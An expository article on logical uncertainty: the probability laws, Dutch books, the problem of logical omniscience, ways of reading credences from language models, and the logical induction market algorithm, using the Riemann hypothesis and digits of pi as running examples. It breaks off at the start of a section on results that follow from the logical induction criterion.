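# How language models represent certainty about logical and mathematical truths

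## What it means to be certain of a logical or mathematical truth

A large language model is a computer program that takes a text and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. People ask these models questions about logic and mathematics, where probability theory requires a perfect reasoner to be completely certain of every logical truth and equally confident in any two logically equivalent statements. No reasoner with limited computing power, human or machine, can do this for every statement. Philosophers and mathematicians have therefore asked what a limited reasoner should do instead, and researchers have begun to measure how language models behave.

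### Necessary truths and tautologies

A necessary truth is a statement that could not have been false. The usual examples are truths of logic and theorems of arithmetic, such as "17 × 23 = 391". Whether "it rained in Lisbon yesterday" is true, by contrast, depends on the weather, and someone who doubts it lacks a fact that a weather record would supply.

A tautology is a statement that is true by its logical form alone, such as "it is raining or it is not raining". This statement stays true if any other sentence replaces "it is raining" in both places. Every tautology is a necessary truth, but the multiplication above is not a tautology, because its truth depends on the numbers in it. Replacing 23 with 24 would make it false.

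People are often unsure of necessary truths. Yuan's (2016) post *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* uses the example of the 10^100th digit of pi. Most people would give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 1/10, even though the digit has a fixed value. Similarly, before anyone has checked a large number N for divisors, a reasonable probability that N is prime is about 1/ln N, or roughly 1 in 230 for a hundred-digit number. No observation of the outside world would settle either question. Theorists use the term "logical uncertainty" for this kind of doubt, in which a person has the definitions that determine the answer but lacks the computing power to work it out.

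### The Riemann hypothesis

Doubt of this kind can last for generations. Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859, and no one has yet proved or disproved it. It concerns the zeta function, which for suitable inputs s is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + …. Mathematicians extend the function to other inputs by a standard method. According to the hypothesis, every non-real input at which the function equals zero has a real part of exactly 1/2.

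A smooth function called li(x) approximates π(x), the number of primes up to x. The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when the gap between the two never exceeds some fixed multiple of √x · log x. At x = 1,000,000, there are 78,498 primes, and li(x) is too high by about 130.

Ivić's *On some reasons for doubting the Riemann hypothesis*, first presented in 1996, points out that Riemann himself wrote only that the hypothesis was "very likely". Ivić accepted that most mathematicians believed it and had several valid reasons to. The most concrete was that the first 1.5 billion zeros of the zeta function all lay on the critical line. But numerical evidence had misled people before. Carl Friedrich Gauss noticed that π(x) is smaller than li(x), and the inequality held at every x for which anyone had computed both. J. E. Littlewood nevertheless proved that it fails for some arbitrarily large x, and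 Herman te Riele later showed that a failure occurs somewhere below 6.69 × 10^370, far beyond the reach of direct computation. Ivić also discussed a close relative of the zeta function, the Davenport-Heilbronn function, which has a similar symmetry but infinitely many zeros off the line.

According to mathematical folklore, Littlewood and Paul Turán thought the Riemann hypothesis was false. Blanc (2017), in *A new reason for doubting the Riemann hypothesis*, argued that counterexamples might plausibly lie near unusually high peaks of the zeta function. *Currently there are no reasons to doubt the Riemann Hypothesis* (2022) rejected all five published arguments for doubting it and suggested that someone might write a companion paper on the lack of good reasons to believe it.

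The Riemann Hypothesis was settled on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof. Yates (2026) reported that day, in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, that he had worked with Anthropic's language model Claude. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. A day later, the communities around Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, certified that it was correct. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks, two of which concern the statement of the hypothesis. Experts had vetted Mathlib's wording, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly that statement. Several separately written checking programs also accepted every step of the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files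 for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that all 175,187 modules compiled without error and that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

The hypothesis was as true in 1996 as it is now, but Ivić's doubts were reasonable given what anyone could work out at the time.

### What the probability laws require

A credence is a degree of belief in a statement, on a scale from 0 to 1. Coherence is the agreement of a set of credences with the laws of probability. In plain form, four of those laws matter here:

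- A tautology gets credence 1.
- Logically equivalent statements, those true in exactly the same possible cases, get equal credence.
- A statement gets no more credence than any of its consequences.
- The credences of a statement and its negation sum to 1, a rule known as negation complementarity.

Credence can be pictured as a total weight of 1 spread over all possible cases, with a statement's credence being the weight of the cases in which it is true. A tautology is true in every case, so its credence is 1. The same picture also explains why, if A implies B, B's credence is at least as high as A's, since B is true in every case where A is true.

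The laws also follow from the shorter list that Yuan starts from: the rule for tautologies, the rule for equivalent statements, and the addition rule P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B). If A is a tautology, then "A and B" is equivalent to B and "A and not B" is equivalent to "not B", so the addition rule becomes 1 = P(B) + P(not B), which is negation complementarity. For the law about consequences, suppose A implies B. Then "B and A" is equivalent to A, so applying the addition rule to B gives P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A). Since no probability is negative, P(B) cannot be smaller than P(A).

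The Riemann hypothesis shows how much this asks. Besides the version about counting primes, Ivić gives one that does not mention primes at all. It uses a sequence μ(n), built by simple arithmetic, whose terms are all 1, −1 or 0, and it limits how fast the running total of that sequence can grow. A mathematician who in 1980 gave 0.9 to the statement about zeros should have given 0.9 to the statement about running totals too, with or without having heard that they are equivalent. In 1897 Franz Mertens had proposed a tighter limit, under which the total always stays below √x in size. His conjecture implies the Riemann hypothesis, so the same mathematician should have given it 0.9 at most. (It too rested on numerical evidence, and Andrew Odlyzko and te Riele disproved it in 1985.)

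A fully coherent reasoner who gives the axioms of arithmetic credence 1 must also give credence 1 to every theorem that follows from them, because the theorems are true in every case where the axioms are. This includes the correct value of the 10^100th digit of pi, so giving that value a credence of 1/10 breaks the laws of probability. Philosophers disagree about whether a reasoner who never breaks these laws is a useful ideal for anyone else.

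### A Dutch book

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used betting to explain why anyone should obey these laws. If a share pays 1 when a statement is true and nothing when it is false, a believer whose credence in the statement is 0.7 regards 0.70 as a fair price for buying or selling the share. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair by the believer's own credences, that together lose money whatever is true.

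*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) gives the example of a system that assigns a probability of 0.7 to a claim being supported and 0.6 to it not being supported. A bettor sells the system one share in each statement, for 0.70 and 0.60.

| | The claim is supported | The claim is not supported |
|---|---|---|
| Believer pays for the two shares | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Share in "supported" pays | 1.00 | 0 |
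| Share in "not supported" pays | 0 | 1.00 |
| Believer's loss | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The bettor keeps 0.30 without knowing anything about the claim. If the two credences had summed to less than 1, say 0.4 and 0.3, the bettor would have bought the shares for 0.70 and collected 1. In general, the sure loss on a pair with credences p and q is |p + q − 1|.

Violating the other laws of probability also exposes a believer to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Someone who assigns 0.9 to "it is raining or it is not raining" will sell for 0.90 a share that always pays 1, and so lose 0.10. Someone who assigns 0.8 to the Riemann hypothesis and 0.6 to an equivalent statement will buy a share in the first at 0.80 and sell a share in the second at 0.60. The payouts cancel, so they lose 0.20 whether or not the hypothesis is true.

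The argument is weaker for hard mathematics. If someone gives each possible value of a distant digit of pi a probability of 1/10, a bettor must compute the digit to exploit them, and if nobody can, the believer is in no practical danger. Yuan therefore calls immunity to every possible Dutch book much too strong a requirement for a reasoner with limited computing power. The bets in the table above, however, only require recognising the word "not".

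### Near-certainty, coherence and calibration

People want several things from a model's probabilities, and these are easy to confuse. One is near-certainty about necessary truths, such as giving "17 × 23 = 391" a probability close to 1. Another is coherence, especially that the probabilities stay the same when a statement is reworded without changing its meaning. A third is calibration, which means that stated confidence matches how often the statements are true, so that about 80% of all statements given a probability of 0.8 are true.

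A program that gives 0.5 to every yes/no statement can pass some tests of coherence and calibration without distinguishing true statements from false ones. It satisfies negation complementarity, since its probabilities for a statement and its negation sum to 1, and it treats equivalent statements alike. If the test includes every statement together with its negation, exactly half of the items are true, so the program is also perfectly calibrated. It would fail a fuller test of coherence, because it gives tautologies 0.5 instead of 1.

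A model can also be calibrated without being coherent. Suppose a model is asked about 40 statements and their negations, 80 questions in all. In 10 of the pairs, it gives 0.8 to both the statement and its negation. Exactly one of the two must be true, so 10 of these 20 answers are true. In the other 30 pairs, the statement is true, and the model gives 0.8 to the statement and 0 to its negation. The model has then given 0.8 to 50 answers, of which 40 (80%) are true, and 0 to 30 answers, all of which are false. It is perfectly calibrated, but its two probabilities don't sum to 1 in any pair, so a bettor could make a guaranteed profit from it on all 40.

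Near-certainty means little by itself, since a program that answered 0.99 to everything would be nearly certain of every theorem and every falsehood. Calibration is a property of a set of judgments, not of a single one. The 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis did not show that a credence of 0.8 in it had been badly calibrated. To find that out, one would have to collect many conjectures to which the same person assigned 0.8, perhaps including the Mertens conjecture, and count how many turned out to be true.

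### How a language model yields a probability

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If only "Yes" and "No" were possible, with scores of 2 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.88 and 0.12. The software then picks a token, usually by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Each probability is the probability that a token comes next, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that the probability of "Yes" after a question equals a sensible credence in the statement asked about.

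Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before the final answer. Asked whether 17 × 23 = 391, a model might write that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 3 is 51, and that the sum is 391. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can use earlier results and do more computation than a one-word answer allows. The reasoning also changes what the probability of the answer means. Once the text contains "the sum is 391", the probability of "Yes" may be close to 1 even if a second attempt would have made a mistake in the addition.

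A readout is a way of getting a probability from a model. Three are in common use, and each can be applied to the same multiplication problem (the figures below are invented).

The first-token readout uses the model's probabilities for the token right after the question. Suppose "Yes" has probability 0.60, "yes" 0.06, "No" 0.20 and "no" 0.02, with the remaining 0.12 spread over other openings, such as "Let". The yes-answers total 0.66 and the no-answers 0.22. Dividing 0.66 by the sum of the two, 0.88, gives a readout of 0.75. Li and colleagues use essentially this procedure with the open model Qwen3.8-27B. They include variants of "yes" and "no" with different spacing or capitalization if these are among the 100 most likely tokens, and they turn off written reasoning.

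For the verbalised readout, the researcher asks the model to state a probability for each answer. If the model replies 0.95 for yes and 0.05 for no, the readout is 0.95. The model generates these numbers as text, and they tend to cluster on round values.

For the sampled readout, the researcher asks the model the same question 20 times, lets it reason afresh each time, and calculates the share of "yes" answers. If 18 of the answers are "yes", the readout is 0.90. This accounts for errors that written reasoning can hide, but it requires 20 runs, which are still too few to reliably distinguish a probability of 0.99 from one of 1. If the model gave one-word answers without written reasoning, sampled at its own probabilities, this share would approach the first-token figure as the number of runs grew.

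The same model has given probabilities of 0.75, 0.95 and 0.90 for one statement of arithmetic. As Li and colleagues note, a language model has no single probability for an answer, and experiments confirm that different readouts give different values. A test of coherence therefore has to keep the readout fixed and change only the question. The question must also be phrased carefully. Li and colleagues ask "Is it true that the label is not X?" rather than "Is the label not X?", because a negative question in English can sound like an invitation to agree.

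## The problem of logical omniscience

Logical omniscience is the idealisation that a reasoner is certain of every logical truth and believes every consequence of its beliefs. Both the standard logic of knowledge and the standard theory of credence assume it. These theories therefore cannot describe someone learning a piece of mathematics, because their ideal reasoner already knows all of it.

### The problem in two forms

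The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka set out a logic of knowledge based on possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be, in his 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*. In this logic, a person knows a statement if it is true in every world that fits what they know. Someone who knows that it is raining in Lisbon but has heard nothing from Porto cannot rule out worlds where Porto is dry, so they do not know that it is raining there.

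Suppose a person knows A, and A implies B. B is then true in every world where A is true, including every world that fits what the person knows, so by Hintikka's definition they also know B. Knowledge is therefore closed under logical consequence, and anyone who knew the axioms of mathematics in 1962 would also have known Fermat's Last Theorem, whose proof Andrew Wiles published only in 1995. Logics of ignorance have the same defect. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (Kubyshkina and Petrolo, 2026) examines three of them, and in each one a person who is ignorant of a statement is ignorant of everything equivalent to it.

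In the version for credences, suppose a reasoner is certain of A, which is all the axioms that a proof of some theorem T relies on, joined by "and".

1. P(A) = 1, by assumption.
2. P(A) ≤ P(T), because A implies T.
3. P(T) = 1, because no credence is higher than 1.
4. P(not T) = 0, by negation complementarity.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of the 87,653rd digit of pi. If that digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because this is true in every possible case. A coherent reasoner must then be at least as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2.

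### No room for mathematical evidence

In Bayesian theory, a reasoner who learns E changes their credence in T to the conditional probability P(T | E), which is P(T and E) divided by P(E). No evidence can change a credence of 1 or 0 under this rule. If P(T) is 1, then P(T and E) equals P(E) and the result is 1, and if P(T) is 0, then P(T and E) is 0 and so is the result.

A further problem is that mathematical evidence consists of theorems. The statement that the first 1.5 billion zeros of the zeta function lie on the critical line follows from the axioms, so a coherent reasoner gave it credence 1 before anyone ran the computation, and conditioning on it changes nothing. The same is true of a proof, or of a theorem about a similar problem. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 70 million of each other. This tempted Garrabrant and colleagues to become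 more confident in the twin prime conjecture that infinitely many pairs differ by exactly 2. Most mathematicians would find that sensible, but the laws of probability don't allow it.

Logical omniscience also makes it hard to explain how evidence supports scientific theories. In 1915 Albert Einstein argued for his theory of gravity by showing that it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that a Bayesian cannot count the oddity as support for the theory, because the observation already had probability 1. *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (Garber, 1983) traced this difficulty to logical omniscience. On Garber's view, Einstein became more confident because he discovered that his equations entailed the known orbit. A logically omniscient Einstein would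 have seen this as soon as he wrote the equations down.

### Coherence with what the reasoner has worked out

A Dutch book loses money in every possible case, so whether a set of bets is a Dutch book depends on which cases count as possible. In 1967, Ian Hacking proposed avoiding the problem of logical omniscience by counting as possible every case that the reasoner has not yet ruled out, even if it is logically impossible. *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew 2020) develops the proposal in detail.

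In his example, a person has credences in three sentences, A, B and C, where C is in fact "A or B". Until the person notices this, all eight combinations of true and false are open, so no credences expose them to a Dutch book, not even 0.6 in A and 0.2 in C. Once they notice it, four combinations remain, and their credence in C must be at least as high as their credence in either A or B, and no higher than the sum of the two.

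A person learns by ruling out cases and rescaling the credences in the rest. Suppose the person now starts with credences of 1/4 in A, 2/3 in B and 3/4 in "A or B", and then learns that A and B are not both true.

| Case | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both true | 2/12 | 0 |
| Only A true | 1/12 | 1/10 |
| Only B true | 6/12 | 6/10 |
| Neither true | 3/12 | 3/10 |

Their credence in A falls to 1/10, in B to 3/5 and in "A or B" to 7/10. The arithmetic is the same whether they learned this by deduction or by observation.

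Philosophers call some of the open cases impossible worlds. Pettigrew mentions one in which the axioms of arithmetic are true but there are only finitely many primes. Hintikka's logic can also include such worlds. A person who cannot yet exclude a world where A is true and B is false can then know A without knowing B, even if A implies B.

It is hard to decide which impossible worlds to allow. Allowing all of them puts no logical constraints on a person's beliefs, and allowing none brings back omniscience. Some philosophers allow worlds with subtle contradictions and exclude those with blatant ones, but then they have to say which contradictions are subtle. Pettigrew instead starts from a theorem of the statistician I. J. Good, by which information that takes no effort or resources to get never makes a person expect worse results from their later decisions. Reasoning does take time and effort,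 so a person ought to do more of it when the expected benefit outweighs them. A first-year student may reasonably doubt Peirce's law, ((p → q) → p) → p, before filling in the four rows of its truth table, but someone who has taught logic for years can't reasonably doubt it.

This seems right about the student, but it also lets someone who has not computed the 10^100th digit of pi give 0.99 to its being a 7, so long as their credences in the ten digits sum to 1. Hacking's approach gives no reason to prefer 1/10. Garrabrant and colleagues raise this objection to relaxing the laws of probability only until someone finds a proof, and their own answer treats credences as prices in a market. Appealing to the effort of calculation also leads to a regress, since working out whether a calculation is worth doing is itself a calculation.

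Kubyshkina and Petrolo instead keep ordinary possible worlds and add a condition about topics. They adapt Robert Stalnaker's example of William III of England, who could wonder whether England would avoid war with France but had no concept of nuclear war. "England can avoid war" is equivalent to "England can avoid war, and either it can avoid nuclear war or it cannot". William could know the first and still be ignorant of the second, because he could not grasp its topic. This handles missing concepts well but does little for mathematics, where people usually understand the question and lack the answer. The logic student grasps p and q, and since Peirce's law is true in every possible world, this semantics still implies that the student is not ignorant of it.

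### Entailment as something to learn

Garber lets the reasoner be unsure whether a theory entails an observation. He compares probability theory to a pocket calculator into which a scientist enters only the statements that matter to the problem. The scientist can enter "the theory entails the observation" as a single unanalysed statement, like "it is raining". Its form does not make it true, so the reasoner can give it any credence without violating the laws of probability.

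One extra condition gives the statement some of its usual meaning:

P(A and B and "A entails B") = P(A and "A entails B").

One condition on a reasoner is that it assigns zero probability to cases in which A is true, A entails B, and B is false. Garber proved that a reasoner can satisfy this condition, obey the probability laws, and still be uncertain of almost every entailment.

In his numerical example, a theory h has credence 0.4, an observation e is already certain, and the credence that h entails e is also 0.4.

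| | h entails e | h does not entail e |
|---|---|---|
| h is true | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| h is false | 0.1 | 0.5 |

When the scientist discovers the entailment, only the left column remains possible. Credence in the theory rises to 0.3/0.4, or 0.75, even though the scientist already knew e.

The example shows that such a rise is possible, but the account doesn't guarantee one. If the top left cell is 0.1 and each of the others is 0.3, every condition still holds and the starting credences are the same, but discovering that the theory explains the observation *lowers* credence in the theory from 0.4 to 0.25. Garber accepted that someone would have to check whether real scientists had credences of the right kind. Glymour thought the solution was correct in a sense but not very interesting, since what matters is which connections between theory and evidence count as support.

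Garber's reasoner must still be certain of every tautology that can be built from the statements in the calculator. This is a much weaker requirement than logical omniscience, but a truth table for 30 basic statements has more than a billion rows, more than any person can check by hand.

### A finite stock of sentences

Haim Gaifman's 2004 proposal also works locally, but it restricts the proofs. The reasoner has a finite stock of sentences, and their credences need to respect only the logical relations that can be proved using only sentences in that stock. By the earlier estimate of 1/ln N, the reasoner should give the statement "8,051 is prime" a credence of about 0.11. The statement is false, because 83 × 97 = 8,051, but a credence of 0.11 is coherent until that product and the steps of the multiplication are added to the stock, when it has to drop to 0.

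People do work this way, considering a few lemmas at a time. But coherence then depends on the stock of sentences, so a reasoner could stay coherent by refusing to consider awkward ones. Pettigrew says an advantage of his own account is that it does not confine a person's reasoning to a fixed, impoverished language.

### Omniscience as an ideal

Other philosophers keep the demand for logical omniscience and treat it as an ideal. Declan Smithies, whose view Pettigrew discusses, holds that rationality requires omniscience about logic but not about the empirical world. One argument for this is that the truth of a tautology already gives everyone a reason to believe it. Garber found the asymmetry absurd, because he thought failing to know the smallest prime above one million was no more irrational than failing to know how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

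Pettigrew accepts a qualified version of the ideal. For a being that can reason instantly and without using resources, Good's theorem implies that every deduction is worth doing, so that being ought to be logically omniscient. It need not know everything else, because its experiments would still use resources.

The ideal gives a limited reasoner little guidance, however, because imitating its certainty can leave the reasoner further from it on average. One way to measure the distance is to square the gap between each credence and the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false) and add up the results. Giving 1/10 to each possible value of an unknown digit of pi scores 0.81 + 9 × 0.01 = 0.90. Picking one value and being certain of it scores 0 if the guess is right and 2 if it is wrong, which averages 1.8 when the chance of being right is one in ten.

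### What is provable and what is true

The four-line derivation applies only to theorems. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms that includes basic arithmetic, and that a computer program could list, leaves some arithmetical statements neither provable nor refutable. The axioms are consistent with both such a statement and its negation, so a reasoner who is certain of the axioms and everything that follows from them can coherently give the statement a credence strictly between 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that their ideal limited reasoner's credences in these statements converge to values strictly between 0 and 1.

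Logical omniscience can mean certainty about everything provable from a given set of axioms, or certainty about every necessary truth. If every truth of arithmetic is necessary, the second requires more than the first, because some truths of arithmetic have no proof from those axioms.

The Riemann hypothesis shows how credence in a statement's truth can differ from credence in its provability. If the hypothesis were false, some zero would lie off the critical line, and a long enough computation could confirm this and so refute the hypothesis. So if the axioms leave it undecided, it is true. In 1996, a mathematician could sensibly have given 0.9 to its truth and 0.8 to its being provable, leaving 0.1 for its being true without a proof. Giving provability a higher credence than truth would have been a mistake, because if A stands for the axioms and has credence 1, and B stands for the hypothesis,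 Garber's extra condition implies that credence in "A entails B" cannot exceed credence in B.

### Whether the demand applies to language models

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask whether norms of rationality apply to language models. These norms do not apply to a toaster, for example, so a toaster is not irrational for lacking coherent beliefs. They assume that a model's internal states represent the world, which is disputed, and ask whether any of those states are beliefs.

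Hofweber and colleagues judge whether a state is a belief by what makes it correct. Being false makes a belief defective, but not an act of imagination. Developers first train a model to predict text, and a state that helps with this serves its purpose even if it represents something false. The text is also full of contradictions, so predicting it well doesn't obviously require a model to be consistent. Developers then usually train the model further, often by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Hofweber and colleagues argue that if truthfulness is part of what developers reward, representing the truth becomes part of the internal states' purpose, so those states can be beliefs and the norms apply to them.

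For credences, they rely on an argument by James Joyce based on accuracy instead of bets. It measures accuracy with the same sum of squared gaps as the pi example, where lower is better. The believer from the earlier Dutch book, with credence 0.7 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation, would get a lower sum by subtracting 0.15 from each, whether the claim is true or false.

| Credences in the claim and its negation | Penalty if the claim is true | Penalty if it is false |
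|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.60 | 0.450 | 0.650 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.605 |

The second pair is more accurate either way. Joyce showed that incoherent credences always have a coherent alternative like this, and a system that aims at truth should prefer it.

But the argument, like the Dutch book argument, depends on which cases count as possible. A credence of 0.9 in a theorem is less accurate than a credence of 1 in every logically possible case. If the list also includes a case where the theorem is false, 0.9 is more accurate in that case, with a penalty of 0.81 instead of 1. Pettigrew therefore draws the strong conclusion only for logically possible cases. If Hofweber and colleagues mean logically possible cases, their norm requires a model to be certain of every theorem, which no computer can manage. If they mean the cases that a model has not ruled out, someone has to explain what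 it means for a model to rule out a case. A model may prove a lemma in one conversation and have no record of the proof in the next.

Pettigrew's cost rule suggests a workable middle position. Recognising that two sentences differ only by the word "not" takes almost no computation, so there is little justification for a model that aims at truth to assign them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, which sum to more than 1. Uncertainty about the 10^100th digit of pi is easier to justify, because there are mathematical limits on what a model can compute before it answers.

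The argument also has weaker points earlier on. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that human raters reward what they believe to be true, which is not always what is true. They also concede that an inconsistent answer is hard to interpret, because the model might be failing to be rational or succeeding at predicting inconsistent text. In related experiments, they trained a model on text whose coherence they controlled, and its probabilities tracked how incoherent the text was. They read this as largely favourable to the idea that rational norms affect models, but a system that merely fitted its training text would produce the same result.

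Much of the practical case still holds even if the model has no beliefs, though. Anyone who uses a model's probabilities to make decisions wants them to be accurate, and the table above gives that person a reason to prefer 0.55 and 0.45.

### Whether anyone can measure a model's credence

Hofweber and colleagues define a model's credence in a statement p by applying the first-token readout formula to the question "Is it the case that p?" and extending it to longer answers such as "I couldn't agree more". The definition does not require negation complementarity (that credences in p and not-p sum to 1), so a model's credences can violate it. The definition is also limited to what a model reveals in its answers, so it does not cover models that lie.

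Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, consider the same formula and reject it. They first argue that researchers who write about a model's confidence mean it literally. Researchers run experiments to measure it, and many want models to be honest about their own uncertainty, which makes sense only if models have some. This is decent evidence of what researchers mean, but it doesn't show that models have confidence. If models don't, the researchers' literal claims are false.

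Keeling and Street find the evidence inconclusive on whether language models have credences. Classifiers trained on a model's internal activations can predict better than chance whether a statement is true, so the activations carry some information about truth. But a state could carry that information without being a belief, and a belief-like state need not come in degrees.

Keeling and Street point out that a verbalised number comes from a random draw, so the model might have given a different one. The sampled readout, which is the share of "yes" answers across repeated samples, depends on settings the user chooses. One is temperature, a number by which the software divides every score before turning the scores into probabilities. With scores of 2 for "Yes" and 0 for "No", the probability of "Yes" is 0.88 at temperature 1, 0.98 at temperature 0.5 and 0.73 at temperature 2. Keeling and Street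 suggest a temperature of 1 with no tokens excluded, because this reproduces the probabilities the model learned. Even then, they see no positive reason to think that the share of "yes" answers equals a credence.

Their objection to the formula concerns answers such as "probably", "perhaps" and "unsure". Leaving these out seems arbitrary, because they express an attitude to the question just as "yes" does, but there is no obvious way to combine a 70% chance of "Yes" with a 12% chance of "probably". Hofweber and colleagues exclude hedged answers because they want to check whether a model's hedges match its credence, and counting the hedges as part of the credence would spoil the comparison.

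Leaving out answers such as "probably" matters more when they have more of the model's probability. If "Yes" has 0.70, "No" 0.05 and "probably" 0.12, dividing the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No" gives 0.93, and counting "probably" as a yes gives 0.94. But if "probably" has 0.90, "Yes" 0.02 and "No" 0.001, the same formula gives 0.95 based on about 2% of the model's probability. A researcher can guard against this by reporting the total probability of the yes and no answers.

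The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that models give different probabilities to "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?", and any formula for credence has to favour one wording. Suppose two such questions yield 0.75 and 0.60. If credences belong to sentences, the model is incoherent because it has two credences that should be equal. If they belong to what the sentences mean, the model has only one credence, and at least one of the readings is wrong. Philosophers dispute which description is right, but under either one, someone who uses the readings as betting prices can lose 0.15.

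## Logical induction, a theory of uncertainty about mathematics

A theory of logical uncertainty should explain why, when nobody has computed a distant digit of pi, a credence of 1/10 that the digit is a 7 is better than a credence of 0.99. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes treating credences as prices in a market that runs forever, and requiring that no fast betting program can keep making money by trading at those prices. This requirement is weaker than immunity to every Dutch book, which only a logically omniscient reasoner could have.

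### Theorems that arrive day by day

The theory divides time into days. Each day, a "deductive process" adds a finite number of sentences to a list of theorems and never removes any. In the main example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, with a proof of at most n characters. Garrabrant and colleagues also compare the process to mathematicians submitting machine-checked proofs to a shared database, much as contributors to Mathlib do.

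Each day, the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 for each sentence of a formal language. As in the earlier Dutch books, a share is worth 1 if its sentence is true, and the reasoner must buy and sell at its own prices. A price of 0.75 on day 40 is that day's credence in the sentence. The prices form a table with a row for each sentence and a column for each day.

Logical induction aims to assign good probabilities to mathematical sentences long before proofs are found. A simple program could eventually be right about theorems by giving every sentence probability 0 and changing it to 1 when a proof appears, but it would be useless for conjectures.

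### Traders and exploitation

A trader is a program that bets against the reasoner. For each day n, it writes a rule for how many shares to buy or sell at any given prices. The trader is efficiently computable if writing the rule for day n never takes more steps than some fixed polynomial in n, such as n³ + 10. This limit can grow every day, but a trader that needs 2^n steps doesn't qualify.

Traders can profit without any information about what a sentence means, for example by buying A and selling "not not A" whenever A is cheaper.

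Some shares never pay out, because the axioms neither prove nor refute the sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value a trader's holdings in every "plausible world". A world is an assignment of true or false to each sentence, and it is plausible on day n if it follows the truth tables for "and", "or" and "not" and makes every theorem listed so far true. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but neither A nor B alone. A trader buys 10 shares in A at 0.20 and 10 in B at 0.30, for a total of 5. Once "A or B" is on the list, at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least 10 and the trader has gained at least 5.

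A trader *exploits* the prices if its possible losses have a limit and its possible gains have none. More exactly, two conditions must hold:

- There is some amount that the trader's losses never exceed, on any day and in any world plausible on that day.
- For every amount, however large, there is a day and a world plausible on that day in which the trader's gains exceed it.

The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the prices. A logical inductor is any computable process that meets this criterion.

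Suppose a reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.50 forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 30, the trader has never risked more than 15. Every share it owns is worth 1 from then on, so it is 500 ahead by day 1,000. The reasoner fails the criterion because the trader's gains keep growing without limit. A reasoner who keeps the price at 0.50 for a million days and then raises it to 1 for good does not fail on this account, because the same trader's gains stop at about 500,000.

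### How the algorithm keeps traders from profiting

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists by constructing one. There are infinitely many efficiently computable traders, so the algorithm combines them into a single trader and sets prices to limit that trader's profits.

1. It lists every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit, and ignores the orders of any program that runs over its limit. Every efficiently computable trader appears somewhere on this list. On day n, only the first n traders take part.
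2. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of 1, 2, 3 and so on. It scales down the orders of a copy with budget b so that the copy can never lose more than b in a plausible world.
3. It adds up the orders of all the copies, giving the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 1/2^(k+b). With these weights, the combined trader can never lose more than 2.
4. It finds prices for day n at which the combined trader gains at most 1/2^n that day, whatever is true.

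Step 4 keeps the combined trader's gains below 1, because it allows at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on. If some efficiently computable trader exploited the prices, one of its copies would have a budget large enough to make the same trades, and so would gain without limit. That copy's weight is small but fixed, and the other copies can lose only 2 between them, so the combined trader would also gain without limit. This contradicts the bound of 1, so no efficiently computable trader can exploit the prices.

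Step 4 is the hard part because the orders and the prices depend on each other. The solution is simple with one sentence and two traders. For example, at price p, one trader might order 0.7 − p shares and the other 2 × (0.4 − p), where a negative order is a sale. The total is 1.5 − 3p, which is zero at p = 0.5. At that price, one trader buys 0.2 shares and the other sells 0.2, so together they neither gain nor lose.

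With many sentences, an order for one may depend on the prices of all the others. Garrabrant and colleagues use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that any continuous map from a finite-dimensional cube to itself leaves at least one point unmoved. Here each point of the cube is a list of prices. The map adds to each price the number of shares that the combined trader would order, and cuts off the result at 0 and 1. If the map leaves a list of prices unmoved, each sentence has no net order, a price of 1 with a net order to buy, or a price of 0 with a net order to sell. Nobody can profit by buying at 1 or selling at 0. The algorithm tries lists of fractions one after another until it finds one close enough to an unmoved point.

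Brouwer's theorem needs a continuous map, so a trader may not switch abruptly from buying to selling. A sentence about its own price, such as "the price of this sentence today is below 0.5", shows why. A trader that bought below 0.5, where the sentence is true, and sold at any other price, where it is false, would win at every price. A continuous trader's order must pass through zero between buying and selling, and the algorithm can set the price at that point.

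### What follows from the criterion

The following results hold for every logical inductor whose axioms are consistent and whose deductive process eventually reveals everything that follows from them. Each proof describes a trader that would exploit the prices if the result were false.

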